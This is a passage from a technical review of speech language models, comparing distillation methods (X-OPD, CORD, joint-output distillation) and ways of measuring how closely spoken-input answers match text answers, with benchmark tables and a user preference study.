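The X-OPD paper compares its method with three other ways of training on the same prompts: ordinary fine-tuning on the datasets' reference answers, offline distillation on answers written by the text teacher, and distillation with forward KL. It tests all four on VoiceBench, BIG Bench Audio, which has 1,000 spoken logic questions, and Audio Multi-Challenge, which tests multi-turn conversations.

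The table gives scores on spoken requests. The average drop is the mean percentage by which a model scores below the text teacher across the three benchmarks. MMAR separately tests reasoning about speech, sound and music, to show whether training damaged the model's other listening abilities.

| Training | BIG Bench Audio | Audio Multi-Challenge | VoiceBench | Average drop, speech (%) | Average drop, text (%) | MMAR |
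|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-Omni) | 85.67 | 23.57 | 89.22 | 11.29 | 5.51 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.52 | 15.04 | 82.66 | 22.76 | 17.49 | 60.3 |
| Offline distillation | 87.08 | 17.73 | 83.31 | 19.62 | 15.02 | 59.9 |
| Forward-KL distillation | 84.26 | 18.13 | 83.03 | 20.23 | 15.81 | 60.0 |
| X-OPD | 93.41 | 28.14 | 89.29 | 3.43 | 0.97 | 69.3 |
| X-OPD, larger teacher | 91.91 | 26.62 | 89.60 | 5.55 | 2.23 | – |
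| X-OPD, typed requests only | 91.76 | 25.44 | 89.70 | 6.91 | 2.43 | 70.7 |
| X-OPD, spoken requests only | 92.74 | 27.02 | 88.89 | 5.08 | 2.52 | 69.8 |
| Text teacher, reading text | 97.72 | 29.31 | 91.00 | – | – | – |

X-OPD removed about 70% of the drop on speech and more than 80% of the drop on text. About two-thirds of the improvement on speech comes from Audio Multi-Challenge. The teacher scores only 29.31 on that benchmark, so a gain of four or five points is large in percentage terms. The VoiceBench score hardly changed. VoiceBench is the only one of the three benchmarks with a safety component, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

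The larger teacher, Qwen3-A22B-Instruct, outscores the smaller one on all three benchmarks, but the student learned less from it. Cao and colleagues suggest that teacher and student should have similar ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect, in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning. The matched teacher is also the better choice for inheriting alignment, as with the DeSTA2.5 answers.

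Training on typed requests alone produced more than half of the improvement on speech. Much of Qwen3-Omni's shortfall on speech therefore seems to come from forgetting, which training on typed requests can repair. The two-channel experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni also suggested this. Training on both typed and spoken requests worked best on the three main benchmarks.

On MMAR, the X-OPD versions lost 0.6 to 2.0 points, while the other methods lost about 11. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can produce differences of a point or two, so the ranking among the X-OPD versions is uncertain, but the 11-point losses are too large to be due to chance.

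### Why the offline methods did harm

Other researchers have reported gains from training on a text model's answers, so it is surprising that every offline method here made the model worse. Exposure bias cannot fully explain this, because a model that never learned to recover from its errors should improve less than it could, or not at all. But offline distillation nearly tripled the drop on typed requests and damaged the model's understanding of sound and music, so it must have disturbed abilities the model already had.

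One likely reason is that Qwen3-Omni had already been trained as an assistant. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained it on answers from teacher models and then used on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or a much larger Qwen3 model. Training on another 27,847 saved answers could probably add little to that. SALAD started from base models, which had no assistant training to lose.

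Weaker models gain more from offline distillation. In *CORD*'s experiments, offline forward-KL distillation raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on spoken GSM8K from 20.73% to 36.05%, but lowered its score on MMAU, the general audio test, from 60.81% to 56.90%. Offline distillation may both help and harm a model, with the harm outweighing the benefit when the model starts out strong.

The form of the input also matters. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* describes TextPro-SLM, whose backbone receives the words as ordinary text tokens, plus one vector that summarises the voice. Its developers trained the 7B version on the original text model's answers, as in offline distillation, and also on tasks such as recognising emotion. After training, it scored on average only 0.7 points below the text model across six spoken benchmarks.

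Without the distillation data, the shortfall was 13.3 points, compared with only 3.6 points when the untrained backbone received the same recogniser's transcripts. Distillation therefore mostly prevented the damage that training on emotion and similar tasks would have caused. The backbone also had less to relearn, because its input was already mostly text.

The details of Cao and colleagues' baselines may also have contributed to the failure. They describe the forward-KL version as generalised knowledge distillation, which can train on either model's answers, but don't specify the mix. If it used the student's answers, the failure would suggest a cause other than exposure bias. If the baselines used the same batch size as X-OPD, one pass through the data took only about 109 small updates. An 11-point loss on MMAR in so short a run is surprising enough that the result needs replication.

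### CORD: giving some tokens more weight

CORD, from January 2026, also has the student answer the recording, but the teacher is the student's own text mode. Instead of scoring only the tokens the student happened to write, it computes the full reverse KL over the vocabulary at each position:

Dₜ = KL( P(· | a, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

When the Baidu researchers measured this for Qwen2-Audio on spoken knowledge questions, 80% of tokens had a divergence below 0.23. The large values fell on words such as "Therefore" and "answer" and on the letters of multiple-choice options. A plain average would hide these values, just as it hid the changed refusal among 99 matching tokens.

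CORD therefore doubles the weight of the 20 tokens with the largest divergence in each answer. It also weights tokens by position, starting at 2 for the first token and falling steadily to 1 for the last:

position weight = 2 − (t − 1) / (T − 1)

Here T is the length of the answer. CORD multiplies the two weights, so an opening token with a large divergence counts four times as much as an ordinary final one. The researchers justify the position weight by saying that large divergences concentrate early in the answer, but the correlation they found was weak (−0.139). For refusals, the extra weight on the opening tokens makes sense because safety training often acts there.

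The other half of CORD trains the model on whole answers with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes four answers to each recording, and a judge model gives each a reward of 1 if it agrees with the model's text-mode answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If three of the four agree with the text-mode answer, those three each get an advantage of +0.25 and the other gets −0.75. If all four agree, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Because the reward depends on agreement and not correctness, the model is also rewarded for repeating its text-mode mistakes.

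*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more gradual reward. It measures how similar the model's internal states are for speech and text input at each layer, and uses a separate model to compare the meanings of the final answers. A speech answer can then earn partial credit for coming close to the text answer.

The Baidu researchers trained on 80,000 maths problems read aloud by a synthesiser. They tested two models on spoken knowledge, science and maths questions. The gap in the table is the original model's accuracy on text minus the trained model's accuracy on speech, in percentage points.

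| Training | Qwen2-Audio, average gap | Step-Audio 2 mini, average gap | Qwen2-Audio, MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.25 | 10.86 | 60.81 |
| Fine-tuning on text-mode answers | 11.36 | 14.55 | 57.39 |
| Forward KL on text-mode answers | 10.90 | 9.72 | 56.90 |
| CORD | 8.90 | 6.00 | 60.01 |

CORD cut the gap by 41.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 44.8% for Step-Audio 2 mini. Step-Audio 2 mini's gaps narrowed by more than five points on each of the general tests, compared with 3.8 on maths. Qwen2-Audio's gap narrowed by 15.5 points on maths, where forward KL did almost as well, but by only about two points on each of the other tests. The researchers say both models improved more on general questions than on maths, which would suggest that CORD taught a general skill of matching speech to text, but this pattern holds only for Step-Audio 2 mini.

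CORD also kept the model's MMAU score close to the original. The score on speech questions fell by 3.3 points, but an improvement on music questions partly offset the drop.

Reinforcement learning alone was unstable. It raised Qwen2-Audio's GSM8K score to 35.59% after 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the score had fallen to 19.89%, below where it started. One possible cause is that the text-mode answers come from the same changing model, so both modes could get worse together while still agreeing. Adding token-level distillation let training continue for 3,000 steps without collapse. The special weights added only another 0.1 to 1.6 points per benchmark. The researchers did not test distillation without reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much the judge's rewards contribute.

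They also report no text scores after training, so their results can't show whether the text-mode teacher drifted. X-OPD avoids this risk because its teacher is fixed.

### When the model also has to speak

X-OPD and CORD were developed for text answers, but many voice assistants have to answer aloud. Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* that a model can answer the same question much worse in speech than in text.

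They studied models that write a few text tokens, then a few sound tokens, then more text. The text guides the speech, but each new piece of text also follows all the sound tokens generated so far. The output-mode gap is

accuracy of text-only answers − accuracy of the text written while speaking

with the same recordings and the same scoring rule for both. On Spoken-MQA, a set of 1,402 spoken maths questions, Step-Audio 2 mini got 75.32% right when it only wrote and 32.45% when it also spoke, a gap of 42.87 points. For Baichuan-Audio, another model of this kind, the gap was 12.41 points.

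Tan and colleagues use the model's text-only mode as the teacher. They have the student answer aloud, remove the sound tokens from its answer, and give the teacher the remaining words and the same recording. At each text position, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words. The student's input includes both the words and the sounds of its answer. Another loss term keeps the student's sound predictions close to those of the original model.

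This method applies a loss equivalent to forward KL to the student's own answers, so on-policy training does not require reverse KL. In the main runs, the student wrote these answers in a single batch before training, so the training is only partly on-policy. Replacing them with fresh answers three times during training raised accuracy while speaking by a further 2.6 to 2.7 points.

The table shows accuracy on Spoken-MQA for Step-Audio 2 mini. For the last column, Whisper transcribed the spoken answers before scoring.

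| Training | Text only | Text while speaking | Output-mode gap | Speech itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.32 | 32.45 | 42.87 | 28.67 |
| Fine-tuning on its own spoken-mode answers | 76.18 | 23.61 | 52.57 | – |
| Fine-tuning on text-only answers | 75.96 | 31.60 | 44.37 | 28.32 |
| Joint-output, teacher's top word only | 77.03 | 40.94 | 36.09 | – |
| Joint-output, teacher's probabilities | 75.18 | 58.92 | 16.26 | 36.16 |

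On GSM8K the gap fell from 29.72 points to 13.04. The method also helped with 1,000 logic questions recorded by people. With a prompt to reason step by step, Step-Audio 2 mini's gap fell from 19.0 points to 5.8. Baichuan-Audio improved less, and its gap on Spoken-MQA fell from 12.41 points to 9.49.

The fine-tuning results may also help explain the strange failure of Cao and colleagues' baselines. Tan and colleagues used the same learning rate as Cao and colleagues and the same number of prompts from the same two collections, and trained for about 870 updates. Their fine-tuning did not reduce the model's text-only accuracy. The base models differ, but Tan and colleagues' training answers came from the model's own modes, so the model had less unfamiliar style to learn. As in the DeSTA2.5 experiments, the source of the answers may matter more than whether the method is offline.

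Training improved the model's spoken answers much less than its written ones. Before training, the spoken answers were correct almost as often as the written ones, 28.67% against 32.45%. Afterwards, the written answers were correct 58.92% of the time and the spoken ones only 36.16%. On GSM8K, spoken accuracy fell slightly, from 36.16% to 35.25%, even though written accuracy rose by 17 points. The model often writes the right answer but then says it unintelligibly or says something else.

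Spoken accuracy depends heavily on the loss term that protects the sound predictions. Without that term, spoken accuracy on Spoken-MQA was 29.74%, and it fell to 11.20% when the teacher's targets covered sound and control tokens as well as words.

The teacher here receives the recording instead of the transcript, so it has the same weaknesses on speech input as the student. A developer who wants spoken answers to match the original text model's would still need something like X-OPD to close the gap on the input side. Another option is the Qwen3-Omni design, in which one component generates text and another converts it to speech. The text component does not have to continue a mixture of words and sounds, so errors from that mixture should largely disappear.

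## Measuring how closely speech-mode answers track text-mode answers

The gaps in the preceding sections were measured against different baselines. Cuervo and colleagues compared speech answers with the original text model's answers, the CORD researchers compared them with the speech LLM's own text-mode answers, and Billa compared them with a cascade's answers. A five-point gap means something different in each case, so a tester first has to choose a baseline.

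### Three references

Suppose the tester has recorded requests and their correct transcripts. There are three sensible references for the speech LLM's answers.

| Reference | Input it receives | What the difference from speech mode includes |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | Correct transcript | Forgetting and cross-modal mismatch together |
| Original backbone | Recogniser's transcript | Whatever the speech LLM loses or gains relative to a cascade |
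| Speech LLM in text mode | Correct transcript | Cross-modal mismatch alone |

The reference for measuring how much alignment has carried over is the original backbone's output on the correct transcript, because that is the right-hand side of the inheritance equation. Computing it requires the original text model, which the developer of a closed system may never have released.

A developer deciding whether to use a speech LLM at all will care more about how it compares with the cascade, since that is the alternative. The cascade is easier to match than the text model because it loses accuracy too. On Cuervo and colleagues' six spoken benchmarks, Whisper cascades scored 2.2 to 2.5 points below the same text models given the correct words, so a speech LLM that tied with its cascade would also be about that far behind. Cascades can do much worse on poor recordings, and AudioChatLlama beat its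 cascade on questions that the recogniser had garbled.

The speech LLM's own text mode is the easiest reference to run, and it isolates the effect of audio input. However, a model that has got worse at both text and speech can still look perfectly consistent.

The first two references are valid only when they use the speech model's own backbone. For example, DiVA appeared to lose three points on text, but this may only be because it was compared with a text model whose weights differ from its backbone's.

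Two models with similar accuracy on text can still make different errors. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical transcripts to GPT-5.2, which reads only text, and to gpt-audio-1.5, which also accepts sound. Their accuracy in recognising emotion differed by at most 1.5 points on any dataset. But on one of three datasets, gpt-audio-1.5 made fewer errors on clips whose emotional signals conflicted more, while GPT-5.2 showed no such pattern.

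### Splitting Qwen3-Omni's gap

A tester can split the text-speech gap into its two parts by using all three scores from one benchmark. Cao and colleagues report these scores for BIG Bench Audio, the set of 1,000 spoken logic questions. The text model Qwen3-A3B-Instruct scored 97.72 on the written questions. Qwen3-Omni scored 92.10 on the same written questions and 85.67 on the recordings.

forgetting = 97.72 − 92.10 = 5.62 points

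mismatch = 92.10 − 85.67 = 6.43 points

text-speech gap = 5.62 + 6.43 = 12.05 points

Accuracy differences add up exactly, unlike KL divergences. A tester who compared only Qwen3-Omni's two modes would have found about half of the gap.

With 1,000 questions, each of the two parts has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.4 points from the choice of questions. Both parts are therefore real, but the figures don't show which is larger. "Forgetting" is a slightly loose name for the first part, because Qwen3-Omni's developers gave the model its own assistant training, and any difference between that and the text model's training counts as forgetting here.

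The same calculation gives varied results for two other models and two other benchmarks. The last two columns are differences between the scores that Cao and colleagues report. For Voxtral, the original text model is Ministral-3-3B, which they treat as its base.

| Model and benchmark | Original text model, text | Speech LLM, text | Speech LLM, speech | Forgetting | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
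| Qwen3-Omni, BIG Bench Audio | 97.72 | 92.10 | 85.67 | 5.62 | 6.43 |
| Qwen3-Omni, Audio Multi-Challenge | 29.31 | 26.14 | 23.57 | 3.17 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni, VoiceBench | 91.00 | 91.04 | 89.22 | −0.04 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BIG Bench Audio | 74.07 | 66.49 | 62.22 | 7.58 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Multi-Challenge | 17.00 | 12.66 | 13.56 | 4.34 | −0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VoiceBench | 81.06 | 74.77 | 72.35 | 6.29 | 2.42 |
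| Voxtral Mini, BIG Bench Audio | 59.70 | 59.80 | 47.73 | −0.10 | 12.07 |
| Voxtral Mini, Audio Multi-Challenge | 22.67 | 17.27 | 12.80 | 5.40 | 4.47 |
| Voxtral Mini, VoiceBench | 76.03 | 71.41 | 49.55 | 4.62 | 21.86 |

Qwen2.5-Omni suffers mostly from forgetting, which fits the finding that training it on typed requests helped more than training it on spoken ones. Voxtral suffers mostly from mismatch: it lost nothing on written logic questions but 12 points when they were spoken, so more text training would do little for it there. Measuring only the overall text-speech gap would miss this difference. X-OPD reduced both problems, cutting Qwen3-Omni's forgetting on BIG Bench Audio to 0.87 points and its mismatch to 3.44.

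Papers also differ in whether they report a gap in points or as a percentage of the text model's score. Qwen3-Omni's gap is 12.05 points on BIG Bench Audio and 5.74 points on Audio Multi-Challenge. As percentages, the gaps are 12.3% and 19.6%, so the gap on Audio Multi-Challenge becomes the larger one.

### Equal scores and equal answers

Even a split gap is a difference between averages, and two modes can have similar averages while answering individual questions differently. For example, Qwen3-Omni scored 92.10 in text mode and 85.67 in speech mode. If we assume for simplicity that both scores came from a single run, at least 6.43% of the questions went from right in text to wrong in speech. The same averages would also allow up to 22.23% of the questions to have changed in either direction, if speech mode got right every question that text mode got wrong.

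The direct measure is paired agreement, the share of questions that get the same answer in both modes:

agreement = (number of questions with the same answer in text and speech) / (number of questions)

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) measure disagreement between answers to audio and image versions of the same multiple-choice question.

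*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a contest entry, tested one model on English and Arabic versions of 1,000 questions about images. The model got 897 questions right in both versions, 52 right only in English, 7 right only in Arabic and 44 wrong in both. The arithmetic would be the same for text and speech versions.

Scored as right or wrong, the two versions agree on 941 questions, or 94.1%. Much of that would happen by chance, because a model that is right 94.9% of the time in one version and 90.4% in the other will often be right in both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

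κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.949 × 0.904 + 0.051 × 0.096, or about 0.863. Kappa is (0.941 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863), or about 0.57, which is much less impressive than the raw agreement of 94.1%. Correcting for chance matters most when one outcome is far more common than the other. If text mode and speech mode each refused a random 90% of requests, they would still agree on 82% of them.

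McNemar's test uses only two of these counts, the 52 and the 7. If neither version were better, each of those 59 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, so a 52 to 7 split would be extremely unlikely. The test detects whether the disagreements favor one version but doesn't measure how many there are. With 30 questions on each side, it would find no difference, even though 60 results had changed. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that two systems behave alike.

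Shared-error overlap measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Of the 44 questions that the model missed in both versions, it chose the same wrong statement in 34. Each question had two wrong statements, so guessing would have given about 22 matches.

Multiple-choice tests can inflate all of these measures if a model favours a particular letter. When Cho and Park moved the answers to different letters, how much models followed the content or stuck with the old letter varied a lot between models and tasks. Shuffling the options separately for each mode would stop a letter preference from counting as agreement.

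Open-ended answers need a judge, usually another model, to decide whether two answers say the same thing. The judge makes mistakes, and a text model that samples its answers will sometimes give conflicting answers to the same request. A tester should therefore also measure how often two separate text-mode answers to each request agree, since speech-mode answers can't be expected to agree with text-mode answers more often than that.

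### Matched cascades, question by question

Billa applied kappa, shared-error overlap and McNemar's test to four speech LLMs, comparing three of them with a cascade of Whisper and the model's own backbone. To set a ceiling for agreement, he compared two cascades that shared a text model but used a large and a small version of Whisper. Their kappa was between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks that can be answered from the words alone, so changing the recogniser altered few answers.

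Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.75 on sentiment, lower than on news topics (0.93) or common-sense questions (0.78). Their error rates on the common-sense questions were statistically indistinguishable, but they did not always give the same answers. If the systems chose each of the five options about equally often, a kappa of 0.78 means that they answered about 18% of the questions differently. The two Whisper cascades, with a kappa of 0.96, would have differed on about 3%.

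On the news task, the transcript was correct in 81% of the cases where Ultravox and its cascade were both wrong. Both misclassified the story anyway, for example by filing a story about a technology company under business. On the sentiment task, 66% of shared errors involved a faulty transcript, probably because losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its cascade, with a kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on the same kinds of task. Using its own backbone, the original Qwen2-7B, in the cascade didn't raise agreement, and on sentiment kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa takes this as a sign that Qwen2-Audio processes speech differently from a cascade. That may be right, but some of the disagreement could also come from changes to the text model during speech training. Running Qwen2-Audio on the transcripts would show how much is due to this forgetting.

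Low agreement doesn't show that a model uses the voice well, either. On detecting sarcasm in television clips, Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its cascade was barely above chance (kappa 0.05), and its accuracy was 52.8% on a yes-or-no task. On emotion, Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest agreement, 0.23, and the lowest accuracy, 30.2%.

A ranking based on clean recordings can reverse in noise. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Billa's strongest cascade by 2.0 points on clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 with loud background chatter. To measure how well behaviour carries over to ordinary use, testers need to add noise to the audio while keeping the text reference the same.

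### Is the speech LLM reading a transcript inside?

Billa also looked for the transcript inside Ultravox using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to hidden states in the middle of the network to show which words they would produce. In the last layer, 34% of the words recovered at the audio positions appeared in the true transcript. Billa then gave this rough text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and compared its answers with Ultravox's.

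On news topics, where a few keywords such as "football" are enough to identify the topic, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly more than the Whisper cascade did (0.94 against 0.93). On sentiment, the copy's kappa was only 0.14, against 0.74 for the Whisper cascade, and on common-sense questions it was 0.25 against 0.80. Ultravox evidently uses information about the words that this method doesn't recover, so the recovered text doesn't fully explain how Ultravox answers.

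In another experiment, Billa erased the directions in the hidden states that best predicted the text. Ultravox's accuracy on news fell from 82.9% to 0.0%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 78.9%. He concludes that both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio depend on an internal text representation. They probably do, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing among four topics would give 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. Erasing text directions may have damaged its ability to write as well as its representation of the speaker's words.

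### Comparing probabilities

Agreement between answers misses changes that haven't yet altered the most likely answer. Token-level KL picks these up. Let Q be the original backbone, P the speech LLM and y₁ … yₙ an answer that Q wrote to the transcript. Then

token-level KL = (1/n) Σ KL( Q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | a, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the n positions. Both models read the same answer so far, and only the request differs. The same formula with the speech LLM's text mode in place of Q isolates mismatch. A tester who uses answers written by the speech LLM instead will learn more about the situations it gets itself into.

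Testers should report more than the average divergence per token, which can hide a changed refusal when the other 99 tokens match. A tester who cares about refusals should separately report the divergence over the first few tokens and the largest values. The sum over all tokens is also useful because, averaged over enough sampled answers, it approximates the divergence between whole answers.

Wu and Xu found an average difference of 0.28 between runs of the same text model. By their bound, this allows a KL divergence of up to 0.28² / 2, or about 0.04 nats, so a smaller measured divergence between speech-mode and text-mode answers could come from the software alone.

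Token-level KL requires each model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Without them, a tester can only ask the same thing many times in each mode and compare how often each kind of answer appears. Smaller differences require many more samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 30 answers in each mode. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 200.

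Comparing hidden states takes less compute than comparing answers, but the results are harder to interpret. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) reports that in two older models, Seamless and SALMONN, a spoken sentence and its own text were usually less similar inside the model than the text and its closest translation. Speech and text were closer in SONAR, which its developers had trained to bring them together.

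A difference between hidden states does not always change the model's answer. Cho and Park trained a simple classifier to predict, from hidden states, when a model would answer the audio and image versions of a question differently. Most of the information useful for this prediction lay outside the few directions that carried the answer. Shifting the hidden state along the directions that predicted disagreement changed the answers no more than shifting it along random ones. Shifting it along the answer directions for only one input type caused disagreement, while doing so for both mostly did not. Their tests did not include text versions of the questions, but the same could easily hold for speech and text. A similarity score is useful for finding where a problem arises, but a tester still has to compare the answers.

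### VoiceBench

VoiceBench, the spoken benchmark used most often in this work, contains 5,783 single requests, most of them adapted from text benchmarks and read aloud by a speech synthesiser. Lu and colleagues tested DeSTA2.5 on it, along with a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the same Llama 3.1 8B answers. The table shows their results and DiVA's. A model judge scores the first three parts of the benchmark out of 5, and the other scores are percentages.

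| Part | Cascade | DeSTA2.5 | DiVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open requests) | 4.53 | 4.41 | 3.67 |
| CommonEval (open requests) | 4.04 | 3.99 | 3.54 |
| WildVoice (open requests) | 4.16 | 3.80 | 3.74 |
| SD-QA (factual questions in regional accents) | 70.43 | 60.04 | 57.05 |
| MMSU (knowledge) | 62.43 | 60.87 | 25.76 |
| OpenbookQA (science, multiple choice) | 72.53 | 74.06 | 25.49 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.70 | 67.00 | 51.80 |
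| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.53 | 66.42 | 39.15 |
| Overall | 77.48 | 74.52 | 57.39 |

The overall score is an unweighted average of nine parts, with scores out of 5 multiplied by 20. The worst possible answer to an open request, which scores 1, therefore still gets 20 points out of 100. The ninth part, AdvBench, measures refusals, and all three systems score about 98 on it. Leaving it out lowers the overall scores to 74.9, 71.6 and 52.3 and slightly widens both gaps.

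DeSTA2.5 came closest to the cascade among the open speech LLMs in Lu and colleagues' comparison. Its predecessor DeSTA2 scored 69.31, Phi-4-Multimodal 64.32 and Qwen2-Audio 55.80. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio beat the cascade, with 86.75. In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-Audio scored 89.69 on speech, about three points below GPT-4o's 92.61 on the same requests as text.

These figures give only a rough comparison of how well DeSTA's and DiVA's training preserve their backbones. DiVA has an older backbone, Llama 3, so the Llama 3.1 cascade is the wrong reference for it, and some of the 20-point gap comes from the text model. The results on individual parts of the test are more informative. DiVA was only three points behind DeSTA2.5 on short factual questions, but it scored no better than guessing on OpenbookQA, which has four options per question. DiVA was trained on single sentences, and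 a question with its options read aloud is much longer, so input length seems a likelier cause of the low score than the choice of loss.

DeSTA2.5 has the opposite advantage, because it also receives Whisper's transcript as text and may rely on it heavily. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) reports that when a recording and a written text conflict, speech LLMs follow the text far more often than they favour one of two conflicting texts, even when told to trust the audio. DeSTA2.5's three-point shortfall therefore probably comes from adding 64 vectors beside a transcript, and from the system prompt that Lu and colleagues used to make the model conversational, rather than from conveying a request through an adapter. The shortfall was largest, at 10 points, on the accented factual questions.

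Scores from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, reading VoiceBench's requests as text, scored 77.5 in Shao and colleagues' tests, 81.06 in Cao and colleagues' and 82.81 in Wang and colleagues'. The choice of judge and scoring details probably explain most of this variation. This five-point range is as large as many of the text-speech gaps that researchers use VoiceBench to measure, so a gap is meaningful only if both scores come from the same paper.

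VoiceBench is also becoming too easy. In Cao and colleagues' 2026 tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 92.21 on speech and 95.32 on text, and Qwen3-Omni scored under two points lower on speech than on text. On BIG Bench Audio, Gemini's score dropped 14.5 points from text to speech and Qwen3-Omni's dropped 6.4. A small gap on VoiceBench no longer shows that a strong speech LLM tracks its text mode on difficult requests.

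### Speech-IFEval's forgetting rate

Speech-IFEval tests whether a speech LLM still follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as a limit on length or a request for valid JSON, a structured data format. Its instruction-following rate ignores whether the model understood the audio. The forgetting rate compares this with the backbone's rate:

forgetting rate = (speech LLM's rate − backbone's rate) / backbone's rate

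A negative value means that the speech LLM follows such instructions less often than its backbone. Lu and colleagues report the following.

| Speech LLM | Instruction-following rate (%) | Forgetting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | 29.19 | −54.90 |
| SALMONN | 36.89 | −50.20 |
| DeSTA2 | 89.23 | −3.57 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 93.89 | +0.40 |

DeSTA2.5's backbone had a rate of 93.52% in a cascade, so the +0.40-point difference is probably noise. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 47.11%, but there is no backbone figure to compare it with.

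LTU-AS and SALMONN learned from answers that other models or people had written, and their losses are far too large to result from scoring. But the models also differ in backbone and architecture, so the controlled experiments that vary who wrote the training answers are better evidence of what caused the losses.

The forgetting rate combines forgetting with mismatch, because the speech LLM receives the formatting instruction alongside audio, while the backbone receives it alongside text. DeSTA2's rate is −3.57% even though its backbone is frozen and cannot forget. For a frozen model, a negative rate can come only from the audio vectors disturbing how the backbone handles the typed instruction.

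A good forgetting rate doesn't mean that a model understands speech. Lu and colleagues compared different models for generating the training answers. The Llama model trained on Gemma's answers had a forgetting rate of −2.79%, almost as good as the −2.15% for the model trained on its own answers. But on questions that required both listening and reasoning, the model trained on Gemma's answers scored 32%, compared with 61% for the one trained on its own.

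VoiceBench's IFEval part differs in that the instruction itself is spoken. DeSTA2.5 scored three points lower than its cascade on spoken instructions and no lower on typed ones. For a voice assistant, the typed test is a good check of whether it still follows the developer's standing rules, and the spoken test is a good check of whether it still follows the user's requests.

### Other languages

Most of these measurements are in English, which is also the language in which the backbones are strongest. A tester working in another language needs a text reference in that language. Otherwise the text model's own weakness in, say, Hindi will look like a loss from speech. The extra cost of speaking a language L is

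(text score in L − speech score in L) − (text score in English − speech score in English)

Zero means that speech costs the model no more in L than in English, however poor its answers in L are.

*MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 27,000 questions about the cultures of eight Asian countries, in ten languages. Part of the test presents the same question as text, as an image with a question, and as speech, so results can be compared across the three. In the main tests, the model hears the question but reads the answer options. With language held constant, models did best on text, worse on images and worst on speech. Accuracy was also markedly lower in languages with little training data, and nearly every model scored below 80%.

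We can't tell from the speech ranking how much of the loss comes from a changed backbone, because the models include no matched cascades. The ranking also doesn't separate the effects of the recording from those of the voice, because most of the questions come from speech synthesisers, which may pronounce some languages badly. Checking the recordings with a speech recogniser, as Cao and colleagues did to discard bad ones, would catch the worst cases if the recogniser works well in that language.

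Zheng and colleagues also recorded the English questions in neutral and local accents. They report that Qwen2.5-Omni did better with the local accent for six of the eight countries and Gemini 2.5 Flash for five, and suggest that an accent helps a model recall facts about the culture. Without the sizes of the differences, this is weak support. If accents made no difference, a model would still do better with the local one for at least six countries about 14% of the time, and for at least five about 36% of the time.

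If the effect is real, it complicates the measurement, because a better answer to an accented question would count as a disagreement with the text-mode answer. Testers also have to score an answer's language separately from its content. BLSP understood some Mandarin but always replied in English, so a judge that compared only meaning would accept answers that many Mandarin speakers couldn't use.

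## Testing what was inherited: user preference and refusals

A speech LLM can agree with its text backbone on quiz questions and still be a poor assistant. Researchers have tested two parts of alignment, helpfulness and refusing harmful requests, in models trained without speech preference data. The evidence on helpfulness comes mostly from one user study, and that on refusals mostly from one set of 520 requests.

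### DiVA against a preference-trained rival

Held and colleagues recruited 53 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, who said they were familiar with chatbots or virtual assistants. Participants recorded requests in their own voices and then saw two answers to each, one from DiVA and one from Qwen 2 Audio, without knowing which model wrote which. The order of the answers was shuffled each time, and each person could give at most ten ratings.

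Qwen 2 Audio was a strong baseline. Its developers trained it on over a hundred times as much audio as DiVA's developers used, with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The only preference data behind DiVA was what Meta had used to train Llama 3 on text.

DiVA won 374 of the 522 ratings (72%), and 41 of the 53 participants preferred it for most of their requests. The participant count is the more reliable figure, because ten ratings from one person are not independent. If people had no real preference, 41 or more of 53 would favour DiVA in fewer than one in 5,000 such studies.

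A speech LLM trained without speech preference data can please users more than a preference-trained one. The study doesn't show how much of DiVA's success came from distillation. DiVA and Qwen 2 Audio have different backbones, so participants may simply have liked Llama 3's writing style. On spoken factual questions, the text model alone accounted for about half of DiVA's lead.

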